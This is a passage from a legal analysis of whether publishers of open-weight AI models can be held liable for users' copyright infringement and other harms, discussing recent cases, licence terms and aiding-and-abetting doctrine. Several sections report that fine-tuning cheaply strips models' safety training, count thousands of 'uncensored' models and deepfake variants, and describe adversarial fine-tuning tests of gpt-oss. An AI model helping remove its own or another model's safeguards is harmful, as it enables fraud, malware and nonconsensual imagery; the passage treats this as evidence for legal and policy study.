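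The authors may have more trouble proving that the scripts had no lawful use. The Pile contains more than books, and NVIDIA argued, in defending its own training, that one of its models had used only other parts. A customer might likewise have wanted The Pile for those parts. The script would still have copied the books unless the customer could leave them out. Customers may also argue that training on the books was fair use. Frankfurt Kurnit rightly describes the ruling as limited to what the authors alleged, since discovery has yet to show what NVIDIA designed the scripts to do.

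An open-weight model publisher's risk lies mostly in what it packages with the weights, such as data-preparation scripts, sample prompts or add-on files. The weights themselves would be much harder to divide, because the numbers that help an image model draw a studio's character also help it draw other things. The studio couldn't point to a separate "character component" that the publisher should have left out.

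Tigar did dismiss the vicarious claim, though he allowed the authors to try again. They had shown that NVIDIA controlled its own tools, but not that it had the legal right or practical ability to stop customers from getting or using the books. He contrasted NVIDIA with a company that runs a central system and can block its users. The authors also had not explained how access to The Pile drew customers to NVIDIA. A publisher that has posted its weights and can no longer track them would have at least as good a defence on the issue of control.

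A ruling on the evidence is some way off in this case too. *Judge Tigar*, published by Chat GPT Is Eating the World, reports that the hearing on whether the authors can sue on behalf of a larger class is set for 26 August 2027, and that Tigar had not yet scheduled summary judgment.

### *Disney v. MiniMax*: advertising with other people's characters

*Disney v. MiniMax* is about the outputs of Hailuo AI, a hosted service that two companies, one in Shanghai and one in Singapore, run under the MiniMax name. Users type a description and get a picture or a short video. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued over both the training and the outputs, and in May 2026 a federal court in California refused to dismiss the case.

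The studios' evidence of purpose resembles that in *Grokster*. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax*, the defendants marketed Hailuo as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket" and advertised it on WeChat, TikTok and Instagram with generated pictures and videos of the studios' superheroes. They also paid Instagram users to promote it with pictures of the characters. The court held that this targeted advertising was enough to allege inducement.

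The slogan alone would prove little, because people can make original films in a pocket-sized studio. The pictures of superheroes are much stronger evidence, since they show customers a use that the studios say is infringing. The companies also kept offering the service after the studios complained in writing, but under *Cox* that would not have been enough without the advertising.

This reasoning does not depend on MiniMax running the model on its own servers. If a publisher released a video model for download and advertised it with the same clips, a studio could make the same argument about its purpose. In *MiniMax*, the studios' lawyers entered prompts, and the court accepted the results as plausible evidence that the service readily produces infringing images. Lawyers could run the same test on a downloaded model, but the results would not prove at trial that any user had infringed.

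MiniMax had also argued that American courts had no jurisdiction over it. The court disagreed, finding that the companies' application to register MINIMAX as a trademark in the United States was enough at this stage. This should matter to Chinese publishers of open-weight models that have no American office but want an American trademark. A publisher that had only posted its weights on a website would have a better argument against jurisdiction.

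### OpenAI and Midjourney after *Cox*

Other plaintiffs have dropped secondary liability claims since *Cox*. After that decision, OpenAI asked Judge Stein for judgment on the pleadings (a ruling based on the complaint and the answer, without a trial) on the *New York Times*'s contributory infringement claim, which he had allowed to proceed in 2025. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026) reports that the newspaper dropped the claim in June 2026.

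The *Times* and the *Daily News* then tried to add new theories of contributory infringement against Microsoft. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026), Stein refused because they hadn't shown good cause for amending their complaints, so he did not decide whether the new theories had merit. He permanently dismissed their material-contribution claims over users' infringement. He also permanently dismissed the active claim of the media company Ziff Davis, but left it free to bring its paused claims again, which concern later models, from o1 to GPT-5.

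The newspapers had based their claim on material contribution, which is no longer a separate basis for liability, so this should not be read as a ruling that OpenAI did not induce infringement. Their retreat suggests that many claims against AI companies relied on what the company knew, and that plaintiffs may find it hard to prove what it intended.

Midjourney, which runs its image service on its own servers, has copied OpenAI's approach. In July 2026, it asked Judge Kronstadt for judgment on the contributory claims by Disney and Warner Bros. (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Citing Supreme Court's decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment*, 2026). Its main argument is that the studios never alleged any affirmative encouragement of infringement (MLex, *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims*, 2026).

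The studios responded that *Cox* does not rule out claims of intentionally promoting infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. They are right about the law, since inducement is one of the two routes to liability that *Cox* preserved. The dispute is over whether they have alleged enough facts. MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026) reports that Midjourney's reply of 25 August accused the studios of relying partly on third-party conduct for which it isn't responsible. The Ninth Circuit had a similar concern in *Fung*, where it warned against holding a company responsible for statements it had not authorised. The publisher of a popular open-weight model has even more reason to insist on this point, because strangers will write much of what people read about its model.

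Even a strong inducement claim over outputs can be slow to litigate. Bloomberg Law's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* notes that questions of similarity and fair use vary from one picture to the next, which will probably force studios to argue each alleged infringement separately. It quotes the lawyer Randall McCarthy as saying it has "never been the law that you're guilty of infringement before you're done painting". That goes too far, because an unauthorised copy can infringe even as a draft. But he has a point that users often change what the model gives them, and the final version may be lawful.

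### The claims about Meta's downloading

Two recent rulings against Meta concern how it allegedly obtained training data, not its release of the weights of its Llama models. Ritti and Whitford (2026), in *Cox ruling in US clouds contributory infringement claims against AI companies*, report that on the day the Supreme Court decided *Cox*, a California judge allowed the plaintiffs in *Kadrey v. Meta* to expand their case. The new contributory claim was about Meta's use of BitTorrent, which sends pieces of a file to other users while downloading it.

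In the other case, Strike 3 Holdings and a second maker of adult films accuse Meta of torrenting at least 2,396 of their films to train AI models. Their contributory claim is that Meta's employees infringed and Meta helped them. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss* (2026), Judge Lee agreed that under *Cox*, providing the computers and internet connections would not be enough to make Meta liable. But the film companies also alleged that Meta had created an algorithm and set up private cloud servers for torrenting. She called these "tools tailored to infringe" and found that setting them up was an active step to encourage infringement.

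Her reasoning mixes the two routes in *Cox* by using the language of tailoring to find inducement. In a footnote, she says she need not decide whether the plaintiffs also alleged material contribution, as if material contribution were still an alternative. The result may well be right, since a company that orders its staff to pirate films is in a very different position from Cox. But the opinion is a poor guide to what *Cox* requires when the infringers are strangers who downloaded a model.

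One of Lee's remarks is more useful to them. Meta had argued that it would not have trained on adult films because its terms of service forbid people to generate pornography with its models. She replied that the terms address what users may do, not what the models can do or what data went into them. A court might give the same answer to a publisher that cites a similar ban in its licence as proof of good intentions, although a ban the publisher takes seriously would still be some evidence in its favour.

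### Getty's American case against Stability

Getty is also suing Stability in California, alleging that the company copied more than 12 million of its photographs. On 23 April 2026 Judge Thompson allowed most of the case to proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getty’s AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability’s Bid for Dismissal* (2026). The exception was Getty's DMCA claim that Stability had provided false copyright information, which Getty based on the distorted versions of its watermark in some Stable Diffusion images.

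That claim required proof that Stability intended to "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal" infringement. This wording comes from the DMCA, not *Grokster*, but Thompson's reasoning is relevant to the *Grokster* test. *Getty Images mostly wins surviving motion to dismiss claims* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reports that she dismissed the claim, with permission to amend, because Getty itself seemed to concede that the watermarks were accidental byproducts of training. In *Andersen*, Orrick had been willing to infer from similar failures in the same family of models that Stability might have designed them to infringe. The complaints and legal claims differed, but Thompson's approach fits *Cox* better, because a model's tendency to reproduce something its developer never wanted is poor evidence of the developer's purpose.

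Getty's trademark claims survived without any proof that Stability wanted people to infringe. Users had reported pictures with the distorted watermark, and Thompson thought viewers might be confused about their source. In allowing one of these claims, she relied on the allegation that Stability itself had distributed such pictures. If a user had generated the picture on a home computer with downloaded weights, Getty would have to explain why Stability, and not the user, had distributed it.

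## Models published for others to fine-tune

None of these rulings depended on fine-tuning. Sony sold a finished machine, but publishers of open weights generally hope and expect that people will alter their models, and they often supply code and instructions for doing so. In the T-shirt example, the base model drew the film character reliably only after the hobbyist had fine-tuned it. The studio could therefore argue that the publisher invited misuse by inviting people to modify the model.

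### The argument for liability

*Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (Atkinson, 2025) argues that a company should not escape liability by choosing to give up control. Atkinson, a former in-house lawyer at the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes open models, would make the company liable for "initial distribution with knowledge of likely infringement potential".

Atkinson wrote before *Cox* and relied on the material-contribution test, so his proposal no longer fits the law of contributory infringement. But a studio could use much the same facts as evidence of the publisher's purpose. The publisher wants people to modify the model and may give them the training code and a tutorial. It also has good reason to know that its safeguards are fragile. Williams and colleagues cite research showing that others can undo a model's safety training fairly cheaply while keeping most of its abilities. Henderson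 and Lemley (2025) say in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that nothing reliably prevents harmful modification once the weights are released.

The publisher may profit as well. According to Atkinson, Mark Zuckerberg has told investors on several earnings calls that Meta benefits from its open releases.

Together, these facts make the publisher look more involved than Sony was. Suppose a company trains its image model to refuse requests for a studio's characters, then publishes a guide to retraining the model on any pictures the user chooses. The studio's lawyer would tell the jury that the company added the refusals only for the sake of appearances.

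### The argument against

The publisher's best answer is that its invitation to fine-tune the model was general. A company that sells blank T-shirts with a printing kit also expects its customers to finish the product. Its instructions explain how to print any picture, and it must know that some customers will print copyrighted cartoon characters, but that doesn't mean it sells the kits to promote infringement. Including a sheet of unlicensed cartoon transfers in the box would suggest that it does.

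The hobbyist also chose the character and the training pictures without the publisher's involvement. Williams and colleagues think publishers probably cannot predict the risks of every modification. After *Cox*, even predicting the risks of this one would not by itself make a publisher liable.

The comparison with the printing kit isn't perfect, because a blank T-shirt has no safeguard for the customer to remove. But the inducement rule doesn't require a publisher to add safeguards. If courts treated a removable safeguard as evidence of bad faith, a publisher that tried to prevent infringement could be worse off than one that didn't.

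Inviting modification therefore amounts to inviting misuse only if something in the invitation points towards the misuse. Instructions for removing safeguards are a difficult case. A general guide to making a model refuse less often might interest a novelist, a doctor or a security researcher, and it has no particular connection with copyright. A guide to disabling the one filter that blocks film characters is much more suspicious. A studio's licensees might lawfully use it, but the publisher would need a convincing explanation for offering it to everybody.

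Fine-tuning also involves copying that may itself be an infringement. The hobbyist had to copy the film stills to train on them. If the publisher wrote "train it on your favourite films" in a tutorial, the studio could accuse the publisher of inducing that copying, whatever the finished variant produces. The studio would not have that argument if the publisher told people to use their own photographs. The hobbyist might have a fair-use defence, although it would be weaker if the stills came from a pirated film.

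### What people do with modified models

In the file-sharing cases, the scale of infringement made it easier to believe that the companies wanted it. A studio suing a model publisher might try to use figures on modified models the same way. The best figures cover language models stripped of their refusals and image models adapted to depict real people, but they don't measure copyright infringement.

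*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by 10a Labs, searched Hugging Face for language models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 and used GPT-5 to classify the 17,727 candidates. It found 3,471 original models whose makers had deliberately weakened the safeguards, and 8,164 compressed copies that were easier to run on ordinary computers. The number of originals published each month rose from about 89 before November 2025 to about 338 afterwards.

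The researchers also found 1,643 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended one of these models. They classed 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, including tools designed for hacking, fraud or writing malware. The others could be used for good or bad purposes.

These numbers are rough because no human checked GPT-5's classifications and the researchers didn't measure its error rate. They also counted web pages where people had posted models, so the same weights can appear more than once. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) started from 17,104 candidates on Hugging Face and, by 10a Labs' account, identified about 11,000 uncensored models. The two studies used different methods, but both found thousands of such models.

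This evidence would be of limited use to a studio. Removing a model's refusals doesn't infringe a film copyright, and 10a Labs didn't set out to measure infringement. One of its findings favours publishers. Chinese models accounted for 38% of the uncensored repositories, and most of those came from Alibaba's Qwen family. The researchers think people chose Qwen mainly because it was already widely used. If people strip the safeguards from whichever models are popular, a court can't infer much about a publisher's intent from the number of stripped copies.

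*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) studied image models on Hugging Face and Civitai, another model-sharing site. On Civitai, it found 34,439 variants that their makers had tagged "Celebrity", with almost 15 million downloads since November 2022. Nearly all of these variants were for making deepfakes, which are realistic fake pictures of identifiable people.

They then looked more closely at two open-weight families, Stable Diffusion and Black Forest Labs' Flux. They left out rarely downloaded variants and used the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349 to judge whether each was meant to depict a real person. For ethical reasons, they did not generate any images. About 96% of the deepfake variants depicted women. The table gives the deepfake variants' share of the sample and of its downloads.

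| Model family | Variants examined | Deepfake variants | Share of Civitai downloads | Share of monthly Hugging Face downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 10,991 | 810 (7.3%) | 8.5% | 0.05% |
| Flux | 4,358 | 1,271 (29%) | 21% | 3.3% |

Stability could point out that more than nine in ten of the Stable Diffusion variants had some other purpose. Someone suing Black Forest Labs could instead cite the 29% for Flux, or the 44.3% of new Flux add-ons on Civitai that were for deepfakes in December 2024. Even the higher figure is well below the 87% of files on Morpheus that were infringing or very likely to be. Counting variants is also a poor way to measure use, since people may make more pictures with one popular variant than with a thousand rarely used ones.

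A *Grokster* claim requires copyright infringement, and a person's face is not a copyrighted work. A deepfake of an actress may infringe no one's copyright, however much it harms her. *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (Huo, 2026) reports on a lawsuit against Stability and SpaceXAI by people who say others used the companies' tools to make sexual images of them as children. The plaintiffs' claims don't depend on anyone owning the copyright in a film character.

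Newer evidence suggests that many image tools have few safeguards to begin with. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes research by the watchdog AI Forensics, which found that seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt. Only 3% had any moderation. A plaintiff would still need other evidence that the publisher of a particular base model wanted people to use it this way.

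Purpose is easier to prove against the people who make and order the variants. Civitai let users offer payment for custom work, and *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) counted 289 requests for deepfakes of women and 31 for deepfakes of men. Someone who accepts money to imitate a named person knows what the customer wants. If the request were for a studio's character, the studio could use it as evidence against the person who filled it, whereas the publisher of the base model would have had no part in the deal.

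These communities don't need much encouragement from publishers. After Civitai banned AI models of real people under pressure from payment processors, users copied more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The users were defying Civitai's new rule, and Hawkins and colleagues think such models probably broke Hugging Face's policy too.

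Despite the many downloads, Williams and colleagues found few verified cases in which a downstream developer's changes caused concrete harm. They suggest that it is hard to prove a link between a harm and a particular modification. News reports usually describe the fake picture without identifying the model that produced it or whether anyone had modified that model. A studio would have the same trouble tracing a picture on a T-shirt unless the seller kept records.

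### What publishers' own tests prove

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail on the modified copies of gpt-oss that OpenAI tested before release. The researchers trained the copies on tasks related to creating biological threats and on hacking exercises.

The modified models did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the company's "High" capability level in both areas. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the larger model had not reached "High" even after this training. Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to release.

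These tests would help OpenAI more than a plaintiff, because they show that the company tried to measure the danger and took the answer into account. But OpenAI ran them on a model it hoped to release. They also reflect the training methods of August 2025, and people will still have copies of gpt-oss when better methods exist. The tests didn't measure how many people will try to misuse the model, or whether it can copy a protected work.

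A publisher would learn little from running a similar test for copyright on a general image model, because every competent publisher already knows that people can fine-tune its model to infringe. If a hobbyist can use a few hundred stills to teach the model to draw a character, the publisher's engineers surely can too. Atkinson's rule would therefore make nearly all publishers liable for releasing a capable model, whether or not they had tried to attract infringers. That is the best reason to reject the rule, even for someone who thinks *Cox* was too generous to internet providers.

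Nobel and colleagues raise the concern that plaintiffs could use internal safety evaluations as evidence in negligence suits, which would encourage publishers to keep the evaluations secret. Inducement claims give publishers less reason for secrecy, because they require proof of intent and a test by itself proves only knowledge.

### Licence terms and safeguards

Many publishers forbid harmful or unlawful uses in their licences. Meta's terms for Llama 3.2 also forbid users to remove its safety measures. A publisher accused of inviting misuse can cite such terms as evidence that it discouraged it. This evidence is more persuasive if the publisher could expect users to obey the terms.

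Henderson and Lemley doubt that publishers could enforce such terms in court. An ordinary software licence works because the software is copyrighted. The owner permits copying on certain conditions, and someone who breaks those conditions may become an infringer. But Henderson and Lemley argue that model weights are probably not copyrightable, because an automated process produces them and they are purely functional. If the publisher has no copyright in the weights, people don't need its permission to copy them.

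The publisher could sue for breach of contract instead, but a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Open-weight licences generally allow users to pass the model on, and people often upload copies under different terms. In the T-shirt example, the hobbyist may have accepted the publisher's licence, but the shopkeeper downloaded the variant from someone else and may never have seen that licence.

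Federal copyright law can also override contract claims that are too similar to copyright claims, a doctrine called preemption, though courts disagree about how far it goes. Henderson and Lemley think a ban on impersonating people or writing malware is more likely to survive than a ban on competing with the publisher. They are sceptical of terms that forbid users to infringe other people's intellectual property, because it would be odd if an AI company could sue its users for infringing rights that belong to someone else. A ban on infringement, the term most relevant to a *Grokster* claim, may therefore be among the hardest to enforce.

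As of 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no model creator that had gone to court to enforce its responsible-use terms. Meta had sent takedown requests to people hosting unofficial copies of Llama, but gave up as the model spread and some recipients contested the requests. A court should not infer much from a publisher's failure to sue strangers over terms that might not bind them.

Even unenforceable terms can be useful evidence. Henderson and Lemley suggest that publishers may want them as a "signaling device", and an inducement case is largely about what the defendant signalled. But a ban is easy to write, and StreamCast had one too. A court should give a ban more weight if the publisher follows it in the places it controls. A licence term against copying characters is worth very little if the publisher's own gallery features variants that copy them. Henderson and Lemley also show a demonstration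 page that Stability operated on Hugging Face without a link to any terms. That may have been an oversight, but a plaintiff could cite it as a sign that the company didn't take its terms seriously.

Choosing a permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, over one that bans misuse is weak evidence of a bad purpose because permissive licences are so common. Atkinson cites Open Source Initiative figures in which these two licences cover more than half of the components in Python's main package library. A permissive licence also gives away only the publisher's own rights, so it can't give anyone permission to copy a studio's character, and it doesn't encourage them to.

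A change of licence could reveal more about a publisher's intent than a permissive licence alone. Suppose a publisher dropped its ban on imitating film characters and announced that users had been asking for more freedom with their favourite films. The announcement would be much stronger evidence of intent to promote infringement than the permissive licence itself.

Under footnote 12 of *Grokster*, a publisher's failure to include safeguards can't by itself prove a purpose of promoting infringement. If the publisher includes safeguards and makes an honest effort to make them work, that supports its case, even if someone later removes them. The safeguards count for much less if the publisher's staff help users bypass them to copy copyrighted characters.

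Courts shouldn't expect every publisher to copy Meta's ban on removing safeguards. Henderson and Lemley warn that the ban has no exception for good-faith research. It may deter researchers from removing a model's safeguards to study them, but it won't deter criminals.

### One model, four releases

The T-shirt example shows how the two routes to liability that *Cox* left, inducement and tailoring, apply to different releases of the same image model. We assume that the shopkeeper has no licence and no good fair-use defence, and so is liable for direct infringement in every version. We also assume that the base weights don't contain copies of the studio's films.

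#### A base model with neutral documentation

The publisher posts the model with a plain model card, some sample landscapes and code for fine-tuning it on any set of pictures. The hobbyist makes the variant, and the shopkeeper uses it for the T-shirts.

The publisher is not liable, because the model isn't tailored to infringement and general instructions for fine-tuning don't promote it. The lack of encouragement decides the question, since the claim that the model is tailored to infringement was always weak.

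The hobbyist is in a worse position. The studio could sue the hobbyist for copying the stills, subject to a fair use defense. If the hobbyist advertised the variant with the character's name and sample pictures, the studio could also claim that the hobbyist induced the shopkeeper's infringement.

#### The same weights, advertised for imitating named characters

The publisher now promotes the same file with a gallery of the studio's characters, names them, and explains how to get a closer likeness. The weights are still not tailored to infringement, because advertising doesn't change what images they can produce.

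The publisher is still liable for inducement if people infringe with the model, because of its advertisement. A mirror site that offered the same file with the neutral model card would not be liable for inducement, even though its users could make the same pictures.

If the shopkeeper made the T-shirt picture with the base model, the claim against the publisher is straightforward. The claim is less certain if the shopkeeper used the hobbyist's variant, because the likeness may have come from the hobbyist's stills. The publisher would argue that the variant was a different product. That defence would be weak if the advertisement had also urged people to fine-tune the model on the studio's films, since the hobbyist would have done what the publisher suggested.

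#### A third party's variant that is good only for one character

The publisher goes back to neutral documentation. The hobbyist's variant is now so specialised that it can draw only the studio's character.

This could happen even though a fine-tuned image model can usually still draw other things. Many variants are small add-on files that users load alongside the unchanged base model. Hawkins and colleagues found that 80% of the "Celebrity" variants on Civitai were of this kind. A court could judge such a file separately from the base model, much as the judge in *Nazemian* looked separately at NVIDIA's scripts. The hobbyist then couldn't rely on the base model's ability to draw landscapes.

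The hobbyist is probably liable for distributing something tailored to infringement, chiefly because of what the add-on can do. The hobbyist's best defence is that people could use it for parody, private drawings that count as fair use, or licensed work for the studio. *Cox* doesn't establish how much lawful use of this kind would be substantial. If the hobbyist had instead released a full set of weights that still drew landscapes well, the studio would do better to argue inducement, using the variant's name and sample pictures as evidence.

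The publisher is not liable for the variant, because it neither made nor promoted it. Its position would be different if it had commissioned the variant. 10a Labs reports that the AI service Venice.ai commissioned an uncensored model from the creator of the popular Dolphin family. If a publisher similarly commissioned a character add-on and released it, the publisher could hardly claim that the developer was a third party acting independently.

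#### The base model with a script that fetches pirated films

The publisher bundles the neutral base model with a script that downloads the studio's films from a pirate site and cuts them into stills for fine-tuning. The hobbyist runs the script.

The hobbyist is directly liable for copying the films unless the copying was fair use. The publisher is probably liable on both grounds for contributing to the copying. The deciding fact is that the script does nothing except fetch those films, and someone at the company chose to write it for that site. The model's many lawful uses don't protect the publisher if the court considers the script separately from the model.

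But the infringement the script makes possible is downloading the films. The T-shirts are a separate infringement by a different person. To hold the publisher liable for them, the studio would have to show that the script was also meant to help people make infringing pictures. This might not be difficult if the tutorial used the character as its example, but it would be harder if the tutorial explained only how to teach the model a style of lighting.

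A small change to the code could reverse the result. If the script prepared any folder of pictures the user chose, it would have plenty of lawful uses. The publisher would then not be liable if the hobbyist filled the folder with stills from a pirated film, unless the publisher had encouraged that use.

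## Whether the inducement principle reaches harms other than infringement

The studio in the T-shirt example can invoke *Grokster* because it owns a copyright. Many people harmed by a misused model own nothing comparable. Someone may make naked pictures of a student from her holiday photographs, or malware may shut down a hospital's computers and force it to cancel operations. If the wrongdoer used an open-weight model, the victim may want to sue its publisher, but *Grokster* doesn't give them a claim.

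In *Grokster*, Souter was filling a gap in the Copyright Act, which doesn't say who is liable for other people's infringement. State law governs most claims over fraud or fake nude pictures, and state courts don't have to borrow a rule from federal copyright law. Even trademark law has a different rule. Under *Inwood v. Ives* (1982), a manufacturer is liable if it induces trademark infringement or keeps supplying someone it knows is infringing. *Cox* rejected the second kind of liability for copyright, and Ochoa predicts that trademark defendants will now try to use *Cox* to narrow the trademark rule.

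A court could still find *Grokster* persuasive. Souter drew on what he called "rules of fault-based liability derived from the common law", and those rules cover much more than copyright. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American law that judges often follow, someone who induces another person's wrongful act is liable if they know, or should know, the circumstances that make it wrongful. A victim could therefore plead inducement without mentioning *Grokster*. But lawyers more often discuss help with another person's wrong as aiding and abetting, a doctrine the Supreme Court has recently examined twice in detail.

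### Aiding and abetting

Aiding and abetting a wrong means knowingly helping another person commit it. The leading civil case is *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983). Linda Hamilton lived for five years with Bernard Welch, a burglar who had no job but left the house most evenings and came back with antiques and jewellery. She kept the books, had his customers make their cheques out to her and recorded no payments to suppliers. Welch killed Michael Halberstam during one burglary. Hamilton wasn't there and apparently didn't know about the killing, but a federal appeals court held her liable for it.

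The U.S. Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) sets out the three elements that the court used in *Halberstam*:

- Somebody commits a wrongful act that causes an injury.
- The defendant is generally aware, when giving the help, of playing a part in something illegal or tortious.
- The defendant knowingly and substantially assists the wrong.

Courts decide whether help is substantial by considering the kind of wrong, the amount and duration of the help, whether the defendant was present, and the defendant's relationship to the wrongdoer and state of mind. In *Taamneh*, Justice Thomas warned against treating these factors as a checklist. They are meant to help courts decide whether the defendant consciously and culpably took part in the wrong to help it succeed. A plaintiff needs stronger evidence of a guilty mind when the help was slight or remote, while a court can more readily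 infer one when the help was direct and extraordinary.

A plaintiff also needs a law that allows this kind of claim. Congress added liability for aiding and abetting to the Antiterrorism Act only in 2016, after some courts had held that the Act didn't cover it. Victims abroad may have fewer options. The Alien Tort Statute lets foreigners bring some claims in American courts, but the U.S. Supreme Court held in a case against Cisco that judges may not create new claims under it for violations of international norms.

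### *Twitter v. Taamneh*: serving everyone, including terrorists

On 1 January 2017, Abdulkadir Masharipov killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul on behalf of ISIS. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Facebook, Google and Twitter. They said ISIS had used the platforms for years to recruit members and raise money, that the companies knew this, and that the companies' algorithms recommended ISIS videos to people likely to be interested. The family didn't claim that Masharipov had ever used the platforms or that ISIS had used them to plan the attack.

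The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. Thomas, who later wrote the majority opinion in *Cox*, accepted that ISIS had committed a wrong and that the companies knew they were playing some role in its activities. But he found that they had not knowingly and substantially assisted the attack. The companies offered their platforms to the public, and their algorithms matched content of any kind with users likely to watch it. Their relationship with ISIS, as with their other users, was "arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent." Thomas compared them to a phone company, which nobody would call an accomplice to a drug deal just because the dealers used its conference-call feature.

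The family's remaining complaint was that the companies hadn't done enough to remove ISIS. Thomas called this nonfeasance, or failure to act, which rarely makes someone an accomplice unless they have a separate duty to act. He also objected that the claim was too broad. Nothing connected the companies to this attack in particular, so the same argument would have made them liable for every ISIS attack in the world.

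In *Reading Minds*, Mentzer (2025) takes the decision to rest on the principle about inaction. On that reading, a plaintiff suing a model publisher could argue that the principle doesn't protect the publisher, because releasing weights is an act. I don't expect this argument to get far on its own, because building a social network is also an act, and Thomas held that creating the platforms was not culpable.

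He did allow that a company might be liable if it provided an ordinary service in an unusual way, or sold "such dangerous wares" to a terrorist group that an attack was foreseeable. He suggested that plaintiffs in such cases might need less evidence of a guilty mind.

### *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico*: selling a dangerous product

Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers and a distributor in 2021, arguing that they had helped supply its drug cartels. The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2025) explains that a 2005 statute bars most lawsuits against gun companies over crimes others commit with their products. The statute makes an exception if a company knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns and the violation caused the harm. To use this exception, Mexico alleged that the manufacturers had aided and abetted illegal sales by gun dealers.

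The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reproduces much of Justice Kagan's opinion for the Court. She had little doubt that some dealers sold guns to traffickers and that the manufacturers knew it. But Mexico hadn't identified particular illegal sales or named the dealers. The manufacturers sold to independent distributors, who supplied the dealers, and Mexico gave no good reason to think the manufacturers tracked individual dealers' conduct. By Mexico's own account, the manufacturers sold to honest and dishonest dealers on the same terms.

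Kagan contrasted this with *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), in which the Court upheld the conviction of a mail-order pharmacy. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year. The pharmacy sold one small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, gave him special discounts on his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods. It did so even though the Bureau of Narcotics had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a supplier. Kagan wrote that an ordinary merchant becomes an accomplice by taking steps to promote the crime and make it his own.

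Mexico's complaints about the design and marketing of the guns are especially relevant to AI. Mexico said that the manufacturers gave some guns Spanish names and decorations that cartels liked. Kagan replied that these guns might appeal equally to law-abiding Hispanic Americans. Mexico also complained that criminals could remove the serial numbers. Kagan held that failing to make serial numbers harder to remove, which federal law didn't require, could not make the manufacturers accomplices. A publisher would make the same argument about safeguards that users can remove by fine-tuning.

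Justice Jackson's concurrence relied on the gun statute, which has no equivalent for model publishers, instead of deciding what aiding and abetting means elsewhere. She had also warned in *Taamneh* that its principles might not carry over to other contexts. Still, Justice Kagan drew her account of accomplice liability from general law, and courts are likely to use it in cases that don't involve guns.

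The Harvard Law Review's comment on the case, *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), starts from the concern that companies have no incentive to reduce the harm they cause others when that harm is profitable. This is a real problem with both decisions, but it is a better reason to impose a duty of care than to treat every indifferent seller as an accomplice, because a company can be careless without intending to help the criminal.

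### Where the two doctrines differ

| | Inducement under *Grokster* and *Cox* | Civil aiding and abetting |
|---|---|---|
| The user's wrong | Copyright infringement | A wrong for which the law allows accomplice claims |
| The defendant's conduct | Distributing a product or service and promoting infringement | Substantial help or encouragement |
| State of mind | A purpose of promoting infringement | Conscious and culpable participation |
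| Knowing that some users will misuse the product | Not enough | Not enough |
| Knowing what a particular customer plans | Not enough | Can be enough if the help is substantial |
| Failing to prevent misuse | Not enough alone | Rarely enough without a separate duty to act |
| Link to the particular wrong | The user infringed with the defendant's product or service | Help with that wrong, or help so pervasive that it supported all of them |

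A publisher is not liable under either doctrine in the usual case, where it offers a model to everyone and knows only that some people will misuse it.

Aiding and abetting can be stricter than inducement on a publisher that deals with a particular wrongdoer. Suppose a man tells a publisher's support team that he wants to break into a hospital's network, and an engineer helps him fine-tune the model for the break-in. Even if the engineer privately hopes the man fails, a court could find conscious participation, because the engineer gave direct help with a crime he knew about. In *Cox*, Sotomayor relied on *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson* in seeking to keep this kind of liability for copyright, as the law firm Knobbe Martens notes, but the majority did not keep it.

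For a publisher that advertises misuse to the public, inducement may be a stricter rule than the one in *Taamneh*. In *Fung*, the Ninth Circuit didn't require the studios to show that Fung's messages had reached the people who infringed. A court applying *Taamneh* would ask how the publisher had helped with the particular wrong, so someone suing over a cyberattack might have to prove that the attackers saw the advertisement, or that the model was important to what they did.

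### When helping a user is a crime

Under federal law, a person who aids and abets a crime faces the same punishment as the person who commits it. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court required an affirmative act that furthers the crime and an intent to facilitate it. A prosecutor must prove both elements beyond a reasonable doubt, while a civil plaintiff only has to show that both are more likely than not to be true.

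Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* compares two prosecutions to show what evidence of intent looks like. Backpage was a website for classified advertisements, many of them for prostitution. Its staff edited these advertisements to disguise what was for sale and taught customers how to evade the site's rules. When its competitor Craigslist closed its adult section, Backpage tried to win that business, much as StreamCast had tried to win Napster's users. Two Backpage officers pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted three more. Prosecutors used a statute against promoting unlawful businesses, which requires intent similar to that for aiding and abetting.

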